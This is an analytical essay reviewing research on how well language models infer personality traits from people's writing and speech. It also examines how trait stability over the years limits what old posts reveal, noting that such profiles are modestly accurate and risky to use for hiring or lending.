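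The accuracy of trait scores depends partly on how questions are worded. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) summarises work by Speer and colleagues in which questions led to more accurate scores when they drew out more passages relevant to the trait. Peters, Cerf and Matz found that how accurately a model inferred users' traits from a chatbot conversation depended on what the chatbot had been told to elicit. Even a long chat log may therefore reveal no more about someone than a forum comment would if they spent the whole chat getting help with a spreadsheet.

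Asking people questions also has a drawback, because people who know they are being assessed can adjust what they say. Job applicants have a strong reason to do this, unlike research volunteers, who gain little from it.

### Streams of thought and video diaries

The most favourable results for zero-shot inference come from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026). The study used recordings from more than 160 people, who either said whatever was on their mind or kept short daily video diaries. Seven commercial language models predicted from each speaker's words how that person would answer personality questions. The models differed in accuracy, and the average of their scores agreed best with the speakers' self-reports, presumably because some of the models' errors cancelled out.

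Wigler and colleagues report a correlation of 0.415 for the streams of thought. By the formula given earlier, this puts about 64% of people in the correct half, compared with about 60% for GPT-4's ratings of Facebook users. This improvement still leaves most of the uncertainty about any one person.

Wright and colleagues describe the agreement as comparable to or better than established benchmarks, including the agreement between people's self-reports and ratings by others who know them. The University of Michigan went further in its announcement, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, claiming that AI may understand people better than their close friends and family, though it acknowledged that the study did not test the models against friends or family. The comparison relies on figures from other studies. In the ones described earlier, friends' ratings correlated with self-reports at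 0.30 to about 0.50, so 0.415 is higher than some of them and lower than others.

The models' ratings were also related to people's emotions, stress and social behaviour in daily life, and to whether they had a mental health diagnosis or had sought treatment. These links are useful evidence because they don't depend only on the personality questionnaire. Some are less surprising, though, because a person who describes a stressful event in a diary will tend to report more stress that day, and a model can detect that stress without measuring the person's lasting traits.

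The later study by Ringwald and colleagues helps to separate the two. They had six models rate diaries from 108 people in the same sample for five kinds of psychological problem. Each person had recorded about 15 diaries, totalling roughly 1,800 words. When they compared people's overall levels, the models' ratings correlated 0.42 on average with participants' end-of-day surveys. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.61, and the highest was for negative affectivity, the clinical counterpart of neuroticism.

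But the participants filled in those surveys about the same days they described in the diaries, so both reflect how that fortnight went. When the researchers compared the ratings with a questionnaire from the start of the study, the average correlation was only 0.28. The 0.42 also comes from a statistical model that estimates each person's underlying average and removes some of the random error, so it is more comparable to a disattenuated correlation than to the raw correlations from Facebook. The 0.28 is more relevant to judging a stranger's traits, as opposed to how their last two weeks went. It is close to what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 achieved on Facebook, although the traits and questionnaires were different.

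### What people leave out

The diaries were less informative about the traits closest to trustworthiness. One of the five problems was antagonism, which includes manipulating and exploiting others. The models' ratings of it did not correlate significantly with ratings by clinicians who had interviewed the participants. Neither did the participants' own daily reports of antagonism, so the clinicians' ratings may not be a fair test of what people do from day to day.

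On other questionnaires, people whom the models rated as antagonistic scored as less narcissistic, less impulsive and more agreeable than people who rated themselves as antagonistic. Ringwald and colleagues conclude that people don't spontaneously mention immoral or impulsive behaviour when they talk about their day, but will admit to it when asked directly in a survey. If people leave such behaviour out of a private diary for researchers, they are probably at least as likely to leave it out of public posts. A better model would not solve this problem, because the text lacks the relevant facts.

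The results for disinhibition, the tendency to act on impulse, were more mixed. The models' ratings of disinhibition correlated 0.32 with the clinicians' ratings of it but 0.50 with their ratings of negative affectivity, and were not significantly related to harmful use of alcohol or drugs. The models may therefore have been rating distress as much as impulsiveness, so a lender who used such a score to identify reckless borrowers could reject people because they were unhappy.

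### Interviews with 518 people

A research group at Kent State University reported much weaker zero-shot results. Its data come from five earlier studies of how people cope with stress. In each study, participants described what they had done the previous day and then answered questions about difficult or positive experiences, speaking for up to three minutes at a time. The transcripts average 2,955 words, and 518 of the participants also completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire.

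Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three models on these interviews. The highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait exceeded 0.15 with any model. Asking a model to reason step by step before scoring (chain-of-thought prompting) did not help. Giving it more than about 1,000 words of a transcript did not help either, although scores based on the first 100 words were nearly useless.

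The scores were nonetheless very consistent. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini three times on the same 50 transcripts, its conscientiousness scores agreed almost perfectly. Different models also agreed with one another. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports intraclass correlations of 0.54 to 0.76 for the five traits with direct prompts, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Two chatbots' profiles of a stranger will therefore often match, but both may be wrong in the same way. Averaging several models, as Wright and colleagues did, removes only the errors that the models don't share.

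The models also classed nearly 300 more people as highly conscientious than the questionnaire did, and the same happened for agreeableness. On Facebook, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had erred in the opposite direction. The error depends on the model, the text and the people, so a user can't correct a profile by always adding half a point for conscientiousness.

For the second of these papers, the researchers removed punctuation and common English words from the transcripts before giving them to the models, which may have made the models less accurate. Standard lists of such words include "not" and "I", so a sentence about not being worried could lose its meaning. But the group's next study kept the interviews in conversational form, and zero-shot accuracy was no better.

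*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 mini's zero-shot scores with self-reports. The correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.16, depending on the trait, and averaged about zero. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Wright and colleagues got better results partly because their participants could talk more freely. That may be part of the reason, but the Kent State participants also spoke spontaneously about important experiences, and the interviews were longer than the diaries.

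The questionnaire also explains part of the gap. It has only two items per trait, and the researchers estimate its reliability (from how well the two items agree) at 0.69 for conscientiousness and 0.43 for openness. If a model's scores correlated 0.415 with a questionnaire whose reliability was 0.90, the correlation with this one would be about 0.36 for conscientiousness and 0.29 for openness. The drop is noticeable but far too small to explain a correlation of zero. The Kent State group also used one small model, whereas Wright and colleagues averaged the scores from seven, and nobody has yet run both procedures on the same recordings.

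### The jump to 0.72

The same study found far higher correlations when the researchers trained models on the interviews. They used 414 of the 518 people for training and the other 104 for testing. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on the training transcripts and each person's questionnaire scores, adjusting the model so that its answers came closer to those scores. In a simpler method, they turned each transcript into an embedding and fitted an equation that predicted the scores from it. The table shows the results, with OpenAI's largest embedding model in the third column.

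| Trait | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | Embedding and equation | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, first run | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

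The 0.72 is the highest of the ten correlations from the two fine-tuning runs. The runs average 0.41 and 0.36, similar to the 0.38 that Park and colleagues got from Facebook updates in 2014 and the 0.415 that Wright and colleagues got without any training.

Still, a correlation of 0.72 for conscientiousness would be remarkable if it held up, because two full questionnaires for the same trait correlate about that strongly. The ten-item questionnaire is also noisy, so the model's correlation with people's true conscientiousness would have to be even higher, about 0.86 if the questionnaire's reliability is 0.69.

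The result may partly reflect chance. With 104 test cases, the 95% confidence interval around 0.72 runs from about 0.61 to 0.80, so luck in choosing the test group is unlikely to explain the result on its own. But both fine-tuning runs used the same split, so we can't infer from their similar results how the model would do on a different 104 people. The two runs also produced different results for extraversion.

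The group's earlier results are harder to reconcile with it. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) used the same interviews and also tried fine-tuning and embeddings, but reported no correlation above 0.26. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini was new in 2026, so a better method could explain its results. It is less clear why an equation based on embeddings now reaches 0.57.

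Another possible explanation is that the model predicted the average score of the group each transcript came from. Before the researchers excluded people with incomplete questionnaires, the data covered 103 firefighters, 61 patients with multiple sclerosis, 254 adults recruited after an injury or other traumatic event, 84 first-year college students and 53 adults from the community. The model could easily have learned to tell these groups apart, because they answered different questions. The firefighters, for instance, talked about what it is like to be a firefighter. Each person appears only once, so the model can't have recognised individuals, as Maharjan and colleagues' network probably did.

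If a model simply predicted the average score of each person's group, its predictions would correlate with the questionnaire scores at the square root of the share of variation that lies between groups. To reach 0.72, about 52% of all variation in conscientiousness would have to lie between the groups. With two groups of equal size, their averages would need to be almost 1.9 points apart on the five-point scale. Real personality differences between firefighters and students are very unlikely to be that large, but a difference in how the original studies administered or scored the questionnaire could produce such a gap.

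A smaller gap could still inflate the results a lot. Suppose a fifth of the variation lies between groups and a model makes full use of this information. The embedding method's 0.57 would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.39 among people in the same group, which is ordinary. The fine-tuned model's 0.72 would correspond to about 0.63, which is still remarkable.

Other results from the study are mixed on whether the models detect personality or group membership. When the researchers trained a smaller embedding model on only 82 people, its predictions correlated 0.31 with the questionnaire on average, compared with 0.27 when they used all 414. For conscientiousness, the correlation fell from 0.58 with 82 people to 0.48 with all 414. A model that is learning subtle signs of personality should usually benefit from more examples, whereas 82 may be plenty for learning to tell firefighters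 from students. Zhu and colleagues explain the drop differently, saying they never tuned the setting that keeps the equation from fitting noise. A fine-tuned version of Llama 2, an older open model, got correlations near zero for conscientiousness. It should have been able to tell the groups apart too, so either the groups' averages don't differ much or its training failed.

It is therefore unclear whether the fine-tuned model learned personality or group membership. Zhu and colleagues do not report correlations within each group, and the appendix tables that their article describes do not include any within-group comparison. A simple check would be to correlate predictions with self-reports separately for each group, such as the firefighters or the students. A stricter check would be to train the model on four groups and test it on the fifth.

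Checking each group separately could also make the zero-shot results look better. If GPT-5 mini rated firefighters as more conscientious than trauma patients, but the questionnaire scores went the other way, the difference between the groups could cancel out a positive correlation within each group.

### Prompting compared with training

Other studies of trained models are easier to believe because their results are more modest. Wigler and colleagues list several. A model trained on more than 58,000 answers to job interview questions reached 0.37. In *Language-based AI modeling of personality traits and pathology from life narrative interviews*, Oltmanns, Khandelwal and Ma reached about 0.40 with 1,409 people's life stories. Speer and colleagues compared several methods on 904 people's answers to open-ended questions, and a fine-tuned language model did best, at 0.53.

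*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, apparently the same study as Speer and colleagues', reports that scores agreed more with self-reports when the scoring was more customised and the underlying model was more sophisticated. Zero-shot scoring performed worst. This fits the Facebook results, where an equation trained in 2014 was more accurate than GPT-4.

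Zero-shot scoring doesn't always do worse. *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?* compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a model built for the task, using simulated job interviews with 685 people, and found the general models' ratings about as valid or more valid. Wright and colleagues' 0.415, from prompting alone, is also slightly higher than two of the three trained results above. But those figures come from different people, texts and questionnaires, so only comparisons on the same data can show what training adds.

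Training should help because a general model has to rely on what it has learned about how conscientious people talk, and part of that may be stereotype. A trained model can also learn which signs actually go with high scores in this kind of text, but it may learn patterns that hold only for that text, such as which group of participants uses which words.

Someone looking at a stranger's old comments can seldom train a model to score them, because that would require hundreds of users of the same forum who had filled in a questionnaire, ideally when they wrote their comments. The relevant results are therefore usually those for zero-shot scoring.

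### Newer models

Language models have become much better at most tasks since researchers ran these tests. Newer models should be considerably more accurate if accuracy depends mainly on how well a model reads, but better reading would soon stop helping if accuracy depends mainly on what people reveal.

The best evidence on whether newer models infer traits more accurately comes from giving different models the same text, and so far the gains are small or inconsistent. GPT-4 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 on Facebook updates. In the Kent State interviews, GPT-4.1 mini did better than the newer GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 performed best of the six models tested on the video diaries, but the researchers still averaged all six because they had earlier found this more robust than relying on one.

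The trend is clearer for embeddings. Zhu and colleagues tried four embedding models on the interviews, and the correlation for conscientiousness rose from 0.17 with the smallest to 0.57 with the largest. Stronger models extracted more from the same transcripts, but it is unclear whether the extra information was about personality or about which group people belonged to. The larger models were not consistently better for extraversion or openness.

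The only one of these studies to use models released in 2026 tested them on AI-generated text. Wigler and colleagues started with 290 real people's answers to the HEXACO questionnaire. It measures six traits, including honesty-humility, which covers sincerity and fairness. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers into a character description of about 1,000 words. A second model, usually GPT-4.1, then played that character in a 24-part interview about the character's life. A third model read only the interview and filled in the questionnaire for the character.

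These scores correlated 0.75 on average with the real people's original answers, far higher than any credible correlation from real text. The choice of scoring model made little difference. Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored stories from three different models, and all gave averages between 0.72 and 0.75.

Current models can recover a personality profile from a long text if the text contains one. When the scores they infer correlate much less strongly with real people's self-reports, the likely reason is that real people's words contain less of the information, or contain it in a less recognisable form. A person may tell a whole life story without mentioning whether they pay their bills on time, whereas a model told to play a careless character will show carelessness repeatedly.

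The experiment can't prove that text is the limit, though, because language models both wrote and scored the stories. The models were trained on similar data and probably associate carelessness with similar ways of talking. If those associations are partly wrong, the stories will contain the same errors that the scorer relies on, and it will still recover the intended score. It would still misjudge a person who is careless in a less typical way. Wigler and colleagues say that their figures are not directly comparable with results from real people's text.

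Trained models offer another way to estimate the limit. If a trained model reaches 0.53 on answers from new people, those answers must contain at least that much information about the questionnaire scores, and a zero-shot model that does worse on the same answers is not using all of it. Newer models therefore have some room to improve on answers written for an assessment. On Facebook updates, the trained equation was only a little more accurate than GPT-4, but the equation could not account for the meaning of what people wrote, so the posts may contain more information than it used.

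Wright and colleagues, Ringwald and colleagues and the Kent State group all tested models from 2025 or earlier on real people's words. A direct test would be to give a current model the recordings from these studies, using the original prompts. This would be cheap, and if accuracy barely changed, that would be strong evidence that people's words, rather than the models, limit accuracy.

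## Following people for decades: how much traits change

In the studies described so far, people answered the questionnaire within a few years of writing or speaking, and sometimes in the same session. An employer who reads an applicant's posts from 2016 wants to know what the applicant is like in 2026. Even a perfect description of the applicant in 2016 would mislead the employer if the applicant has changed since. Psychologists measure such change by assessing the same people again after years or decades.

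### Maturing without changing places

Researchers describe trait change in two ways. Mean-level change is the average rise or fall of a trait in a group as it ages. Rank-order stability is how closely people keep their position relative to one another. Researchers measure it by correlating people's scores from two different times (the retest correlation).

Suppose Dana and two other forum users take a conscientiousness questionnaire at age 20 and again at 40, scored on the scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

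| | Score at 20 | Score at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 55 | 60 |
| Ben | 48 | 53 |
| Amir | 40 | 45 |

All three have become more conscientious, but the retest correlation is 1 because the gaps between them are the same. An employer who wants the most conscientious of the three would pick Dana using either set of scores. A lender who requires at least 50 points would reject Ben on his old score, even though he now passes. If Dana had instead dropped to 48, Ben had risen to 55 and Amir had stayed at 40, the group's average would not have changed, but the old scores would wrongly rank Dana above Ben.

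### How the average person changes

*Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006), a meta-analysis of 92 samples, found that people tend to become more conscientious, emotionally stable and socially dominant, especially between the ages of 20 and 40. A larger meta-analysis led by Wiebke Bleidorn, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), covered 242,542 people in studies published since 2005. It found slightly smaller changes overall, but emotional stability rose more than earlier work had suggested and kept rising throughout life.

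The most recent figures come from *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), which combined eight long-running surveys from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, with 166,971 participants in total. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average conscientiousness rose by 0.48 standard deviations and agreeableness by 0.22, while extraversion fell by 0.78, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40.

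They also asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. Respondents thought the Big Five changed less than nearly everything else, including self-esteem and life satisfaction, although the survey data showed changes of similar size. So people who read a profile based on old posts will probably think it is more up to date than it is.

Over shorter periods, the average changes can be too small to detect. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reanalysed the German survey in Replication Index's *Open SOEP* (2019) and found no significant change over 12 years. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the lifetime figures, because if the rise in conscientiousness were spread evenly over 75 years, it would be less than 0.08 standard deviations in 12 years.

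Changes in average trait levels with age matter most for posts that people wrote when they were young. A model that correctly reads what someone wrote at 19 will tend to describe a person who is more anxious and less organised than the same writer at 40. Posts from the early teens may be an even poorer guide to the adult writer's traits, because average conscientiousness dips in early adolescence before it rises, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Personality From Age 10 to 16 years*.

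Individuals often depart from the average change for their age, so adding that average to a writer's old score may not correct it. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* followed medical students for six years. Their agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations, a very large change, while their conscientiousness fell by 0.25 at an age when it usually rises. Knowing what has happened to someone since the text was written doesn't help much either. *Personality Trait Stability and Change*, a review of the field by Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues (2021), found fairly consistent effects for a first romantic relationship and for the move from school to college or work. The evidence on marriage was less consistent, and studies that compared new parents with similar people without children found little effect of parenthood.

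### Who keeps their place

Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, compiled 3,217 retest correlations from 152 studies. Correlations fall as the time between tests grows, so they estimated each age group's correlation over a standard interval of 6.7 years. The estimate was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, and it levelled off at about 0.74 between 50 and 70. By the formula given earlier, if people are sorted into the upper and lower halves of their age group by their first score, about 60% of children would be in the same half about seven years later, compared with 77% of people in their fifties and sixties.

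The 2022 meta-analysis, which covered 178,503 people, found a much earlier plateau. Stability rose through childhood and adolescence, levelled off in young adulthood and increased little after 25. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, found a different pattern in the Australian and German surveys. Stability rose until midlife and then fell in old age, partly because people's health changed. In all three studies, people's rankings relative to one another changed most when they were young, but it is less certain whether those rankings are more stable at 55 than at 30.

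These figures are mostly for broad traits. The 2022 meta-analysis found that narrower traits and maladaptive ones were less stable. This makes it harder to judge trustworthiness from old posts, since the most relevant traits, such as cautiousness or a readiness to exploit others, are narrow or maladaptive.

### Half a century and more

According to the 2021 review, retest correlations over ten years are usually between 0.4 and 0.6. The review also cites Damian and colleagues (2019), in which 1,795 people described themselves at about age 16 and again 50 years later. Those correlations were around 0.2, so someone who was more anxious than most of their high school classmates is only slightly more likely than average to be anxious at 66.

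People who are already middle-aged at the first test seem to change less in how they rank relative to others on a trait. A study of men who took the same 13-scale clinical questionnaire at about 47 and 77 found correlations of 0.28 to 0.74 between their scores at the two ages. Only 99 of the 281 men were still alive and took part again, so the study may overstate stability. Correlations were lower, from 0.19 to 0.38, for Harvard alumni assessed at about 22 and 67.

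*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) includes both results in its review of earlier work, and its own study covers the longest interval of all. The study began with 1,208 Scottish children, chosen because they were born on one of six dates in 1936. When the children were about 14, their teachers rated them from 1 to 5 on six characteristics, including conscientiousness, perseverance and stability of moods. In 2012 the researchers traced as many as they could and invited the 635 still alive and living in Britain to take part again. The 174 who agreed rated themselves on the same six characteristics, and each asked someone who knew them well to rate them too.

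None of the six characteristics showed a significant positive correlation across the 63 years. The highest correlation was 0.12, between the teachers' ratings of stability of moods and the later ratings by friends or relatives. Harris and colleagues also combined the six ratings into a single score for dependability, which is close to conscientiousness, and found no significant stability in that score either.

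They then fitted a more complex model that combined the two later ratings and adjusted for the general leanings of each type of rater. It estimated a stability of 0.26 for moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness, but only the estimate for moods was statistically significant. With six characteristics, the chance that at least one would reach significance by luck is about one in four, if the tests are independent. Harris and colleagues add that if the model's assumptions are wrong, the errors would tend to make traits look more stable than they are.

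In an earlier analysis of the same group, children whom teachers rated one standard deviation more dependable at 14 had a death rate about 23% lower up to age 66. This is consistent with the weak correlations at 77. Old evidence can help predict an outcome even when it no longer describes the person. For example, a careless teenager may start smoking or leave school early and live with the consequences long after becoming a careful adult.

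### When the rater changes

The Scottish results don't separate the effect of 63 years of aging from the effect of changing raters. Changing raters can lower a correlation a great deal on its own.

In *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence*, Blatný, Koutná and colleagues (2026) followed 296 Czech pupils from about age 12. The pupils and their class teachers filled in the same Big Five questionnaire about the pupils four times, six months apart. Both groups' ratings were fairly stable, with correlations of roughly 0.57 to 0.84 over six months. But pupils and teachers agreed poorly with each other, even on the same occasion. Their ratings correlated 0.42 on average for extraversion, which is easy for others to see, but only 0.01 among boys and 0.08 among girls for neuroticism.

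If a researcher had used the teachers' ratings in December and the pupils' own ratings in June, the pupils' ranking on neuroticism would have seemed to change almost completely in half a year. Girls would also have seemed to become more neurotic, because they consistently rated themselves higher than their teachers rated them.

The Czech figures help to interpret the Scottish ones. Suppose teachers' and pupils' ratings of conscientiousness made at the same time correlate about 0.25, roughly as they did in the Czech schools. Suppose also that the trait itself correlates 0.25 between adolescence and old age, which is about what Damian and colleagues' results imply after removing random error. A teacher's rating at 14 and a self-rating at 77 should then correlate 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. A sample of 174 is too small to distinguish that from zero. The Scottish study is therefore weak evidence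 that nothing of adolescent personality remains in old age, and it fits reasonably well with Damian and colleagues' finding that a little does.

Changing the questionnaire has a similar but smaller effect. For example, 30-year-olds' scores on a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.80 might correlate 0.64 over seven years. If the second test used a different questionnaire, and the two questionnaires correlate 0.70 when taken at the same time, the correlation over seven years would fall to about 0.56.

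The same problem arises when someone uses language models to track a person over time. If one model profiles Dana's posts from 2016 and a different model profiles her posts from 2026, the difference between the profiles may come from the models. In the studies described earlier, some models rated people as less conscientious than the people rated themselves, and others rated them as more conscientious.

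### How quickly a text score goes out of date

These retest correlations make it possible to estimate how well an old text describes its writer today. Suppose the text is related to today's trait only through the trait the writer had at the time. Then

validity today ≈ validity then × retest correlation / questionnaire reliability

The initial validity of a text score is its correlation with a questionnaire taken when the person wrote the text. For zero-shot inference, 0.30 is a reasonable figure. Multiplying it by the stability of the trait gives the validity years later. Stability here is the retest correlation divided by the reliability, which corrects for random error in the two questionnaires. For 30-year-olds, a retest correlation of 0.64 over seven years and a reliability of 0.80 give a stability of 0.80, so the validity falls from 0.30 to 0.24.

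The reliability of 0.80 is typical for a full-length questionnaire. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* reports correlations of about 0.69 to 0.77 when people retook a 44-item test after five or six weeks, and cites results of 0.80 to 0.90 over three months for the English version.

The table applies the formula to Roberts and DelVecchio's figures.

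| When the person wrote the text | Retest correlation over about 7 years | Validity about 7 years later | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 0.31 | 0.12 | 54% |
| College years | 0.54 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Age 30 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 58% |
| Age 50 to 70 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 59% |

With a validity of 0.30, a text score places 60% of people in the correct half on the day they write. For adults, most of the uncertainty is there from the start, and seven years of personality change adds little. If Dana wrote her posts at 20 and her text score was one standard deviation above average, the best guess for her conscientiousness, relative to people her age, falls from 53 to 52 after seven years, and the 95% range moves from 34–72 to 33–71. For childhood writing, validity starts low and falls by more than half.

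The medical students' scores allow a rough check of the formula. They correlated 0.68 on average between the first and third years and 0.69 between the third and sixth. If the first-year questionnaire stands in for the old text, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.68 × 0.69 / 0.80, or about 0.59, between the first and sixth years. The actual correlation was 0.56. Multiplying the two correlations without correcting for reliability would have given 0.47.

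For ten-year-old text, the review's range of 0.4 to 0.6 gives a validity of 0.15 to about 0.23. Some psychologists think adult traits are more stable than that. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) discusses James Conley's 1984 estimate that traits correlate 0.98 from one year to the next once random error is removed. Over ten years, that compounds to 0.82, which would give the text a validity of about 0.25. In Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), Schimmack estimated even higher stability from American data, at least 0.83 over 20 years.

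The disagreement grows with the age of the text. Conley's estimate implies that the correlation between a trait at two ages keeps shrinking as the gap widens, to 0.36 after 50 years. Schimmack points out that it would stop shrinking if part of each trait never changed, for instance because of genes. In a model that he and Anusic published in 2016, this part makes up about 70% of the variation that is not random error. If that is right, the validity of an adult's old text would never fall below about 0.21, however old the text was. Damian and colleagues found correlations of around 0.2 in people first tested at 16, which is much too low for a permanent part of that size, so any such part probably forms later in life.

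### When the estimate would be wrong

The assumption that text is related to today's trait only through the earlier trait could fail in either direction. Old writing also reveals lasting characteristics such as verbal ability and education, which may be related to how people see the writer today. In the Scottish study, teachers' ratings of children's dependability at 14 were strongly correlated with the children's intelligence test scores. Those test scores, from age 11, correlated about 0.2 with friends' and relatives' ratings of the participants' dependability at 77, but the teachers' ratings did not predict these later ratings. A model that responds to verbal ability could therefore stay more accurate than the formula predicts without measuring dependability.

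Mood has the opposite effect. Someone having a terrible month will write gloomier posts and also report more neuroticism on a questionnaire that month. Some of the original 0.30 may come from this overlap, and that part disappears once the mood passes. The video diaries suggest that the effect can be substantial, since the models' ratings matched surveys from the same days better than they matched a questionnaire from the start of the study.

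The choice of reliability matters less. For a 30-year-old's text, a reliability of 0.70 would raise the estimate from 0.24 to 0.27, and one of 0.90 would lower it to 0.21.

The starting figure of 0.30 is probably too high for the youngest writers. It comes mainly from Facebook users in their twenties, and a model may infer traits less accurately from a 12-year-old's posts. Those users had also written their posts fairly recently when they took the questionnaire. The formula accounts for changes in the person but not for construct drift, so the real figures may be lower if slang, topics or the way people use a website have changed. Measuring that loss requires direct tests on old posts.

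## Reading posts years after they were written

Some of the most direct evidence on old posts comes from Facebook data that University of Turin researchers collected in spring 2018. Users gave them access to activity from earlier years and filled in a personality questionnaire at the same time, so the researchers could check how well older activity matches what people later report about themselves.

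### Two years of Italian posts

Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate 1,214 of these users. Nearly three quarters were women, and a similar share were aged 18 to 25. The researchers split each person's entries into the year just before the questionnaire (35 entries on average) and the year before that (59 on average). For each entry, the models received the date, the text, the number of Likes and a description of anything the person had shared. The prompt described both ends of each trait with adjectives, and the models rated each trait from 1 to 7. Each model rated each person's two years separately, ten times each, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each year.

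The table shows the correlations, adjusted for age and sex. All columns except the second use the average of the two models' ratings.

| Trait | Newer year and older year | GPT-4o and Gemini | Newer year and self-report | Older year and self-report | Both years and self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
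| Extraversion | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Neuroticism | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Posts from the older year predicted the questionnaire scores as well as posts from the newer one. This would be expected even if posts do go out of date, because people change little in a year. Roberts and DelVecchio's retest correlation for the college years implies a drop from 0.15 to about 0.14, which is too small to detect when each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.06. The older year also contained about 70% more entries, which may have hidden a small loss. So the result rules out posts becoming useless within months, but it is only weak evidence about posts from ten years ago.

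The ratings changed considerably from one year to the next. They correlated 0.52 on average, whereas the medical students' questionnaire scores correlated 0.68 over two years. For conscientiousness the correlation was 0.44, which would put roughly 65% of people on the same side of the median in both years. If one employer read an applicant's posts from 2016 and another read those from 2017, they would often form different impressions of how organised the applicant was.

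Randomness in the models' answers explains very little of this difference, because the averages of ten ratings had a reliability of about 0.95 or higher. Single ratings by Gemini were nearly as consistent, but GPT-4o's single ratings of conscientiousness had a reliability of only 0.64 to 0.70. People's personalities also don't change that much in a year. Most of the difference probably comes from what people happened to post about.

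Marengo and colleagues see the moderate stability of the ratings as support for the theory that traits last. The stability fits that theory, but lasting interests would also produce it. Dana, the motorcycle restorer from the earlier examples, might write about engines every year and get a high rating each time from a model that associates engine repair with conscientiousness.

The abstract reports higher correlations with self-reports, from 0.18 to 0.31, because the researchers adjusted them for random error in the questionnaire. They estimated the questionnaire's reliability from how well the answers to its two questions per trait agreed, which gave values as low as 0.32 for agreeableness. People's answers are much more consistent when they retake the Italian version, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.90. Adjusting with those values would give a correlation of 0.21 to 0.23 for openness, rather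 than 0.31.

### Why agreement between models is not accuracy

GPT-4o and Gemini agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the users, the same pattern found among the models that rated the Kent State interviews. Such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. If two models' ratings had only the trait in common, the correlation between the ratings would be the product of each model's correlation with the trait. For openness, the adjusted correlations with self-reports were 0.29 for Gemini and 0.31 for GPT-4o, so the correlation between the two models' ratings would be 0.29 × 0.31, or about 0.09, but it was 0.79. Even among people with the same self-reported openness, the models' ratings would still correlate at about 0.77.

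The posts must therefore contain a lot that raises both models' openness ratings but has little to do with how open people say they are. For example, both might give a high rating to a museum ticket seller who posts about every new exhibition because of her job.

The agreement between the two models clearly shows that they detect similar signals. Marengo and colleagues also conclude that these signals are relevant to personality, which agreement can't establish. One possibility in the models' favour is that they pick up how open a person seems to others, which a self-report may miss.

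### Better than random, worse than the average

Marengo and colleagues also report that the models' ratings were closer to the questionnaire scores than numbers a program picked at random between 1 and 7. By this standard the models did very well on openness, where their squared error was 72% lower than that of random guessing.

Random guesses are easy to beat because few people describe themselves as a 1 on openness, but the program that made the random guesses picked numbers close to 1 as often as numbers close to 5. A fairer comparison is to guess the group's average for everyone, which was more accurate than GPT-4o in Piastra and Catellani's data. The typical error of that method (the root mean squared error) equals the standard deviation of the questionnaire scores.

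*Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits* (Marengo and Settanni, 2024) reports the standard deviations for another sample from the same 2018 data collection. The table compares them with the models' best results.

| Trait | Models' best typical error | Random guessing | Giving everyone the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.23 | 2.32 | 1.11 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.28 | 2.50 | 1.31 |
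| Extraversion | 1.76 | 2.37 | 1.58 |
| Agreeableness | 1.62 | 2.42 | 1.11 |
| Neuroticism | 1.47 | 2.26 | 1.42 |

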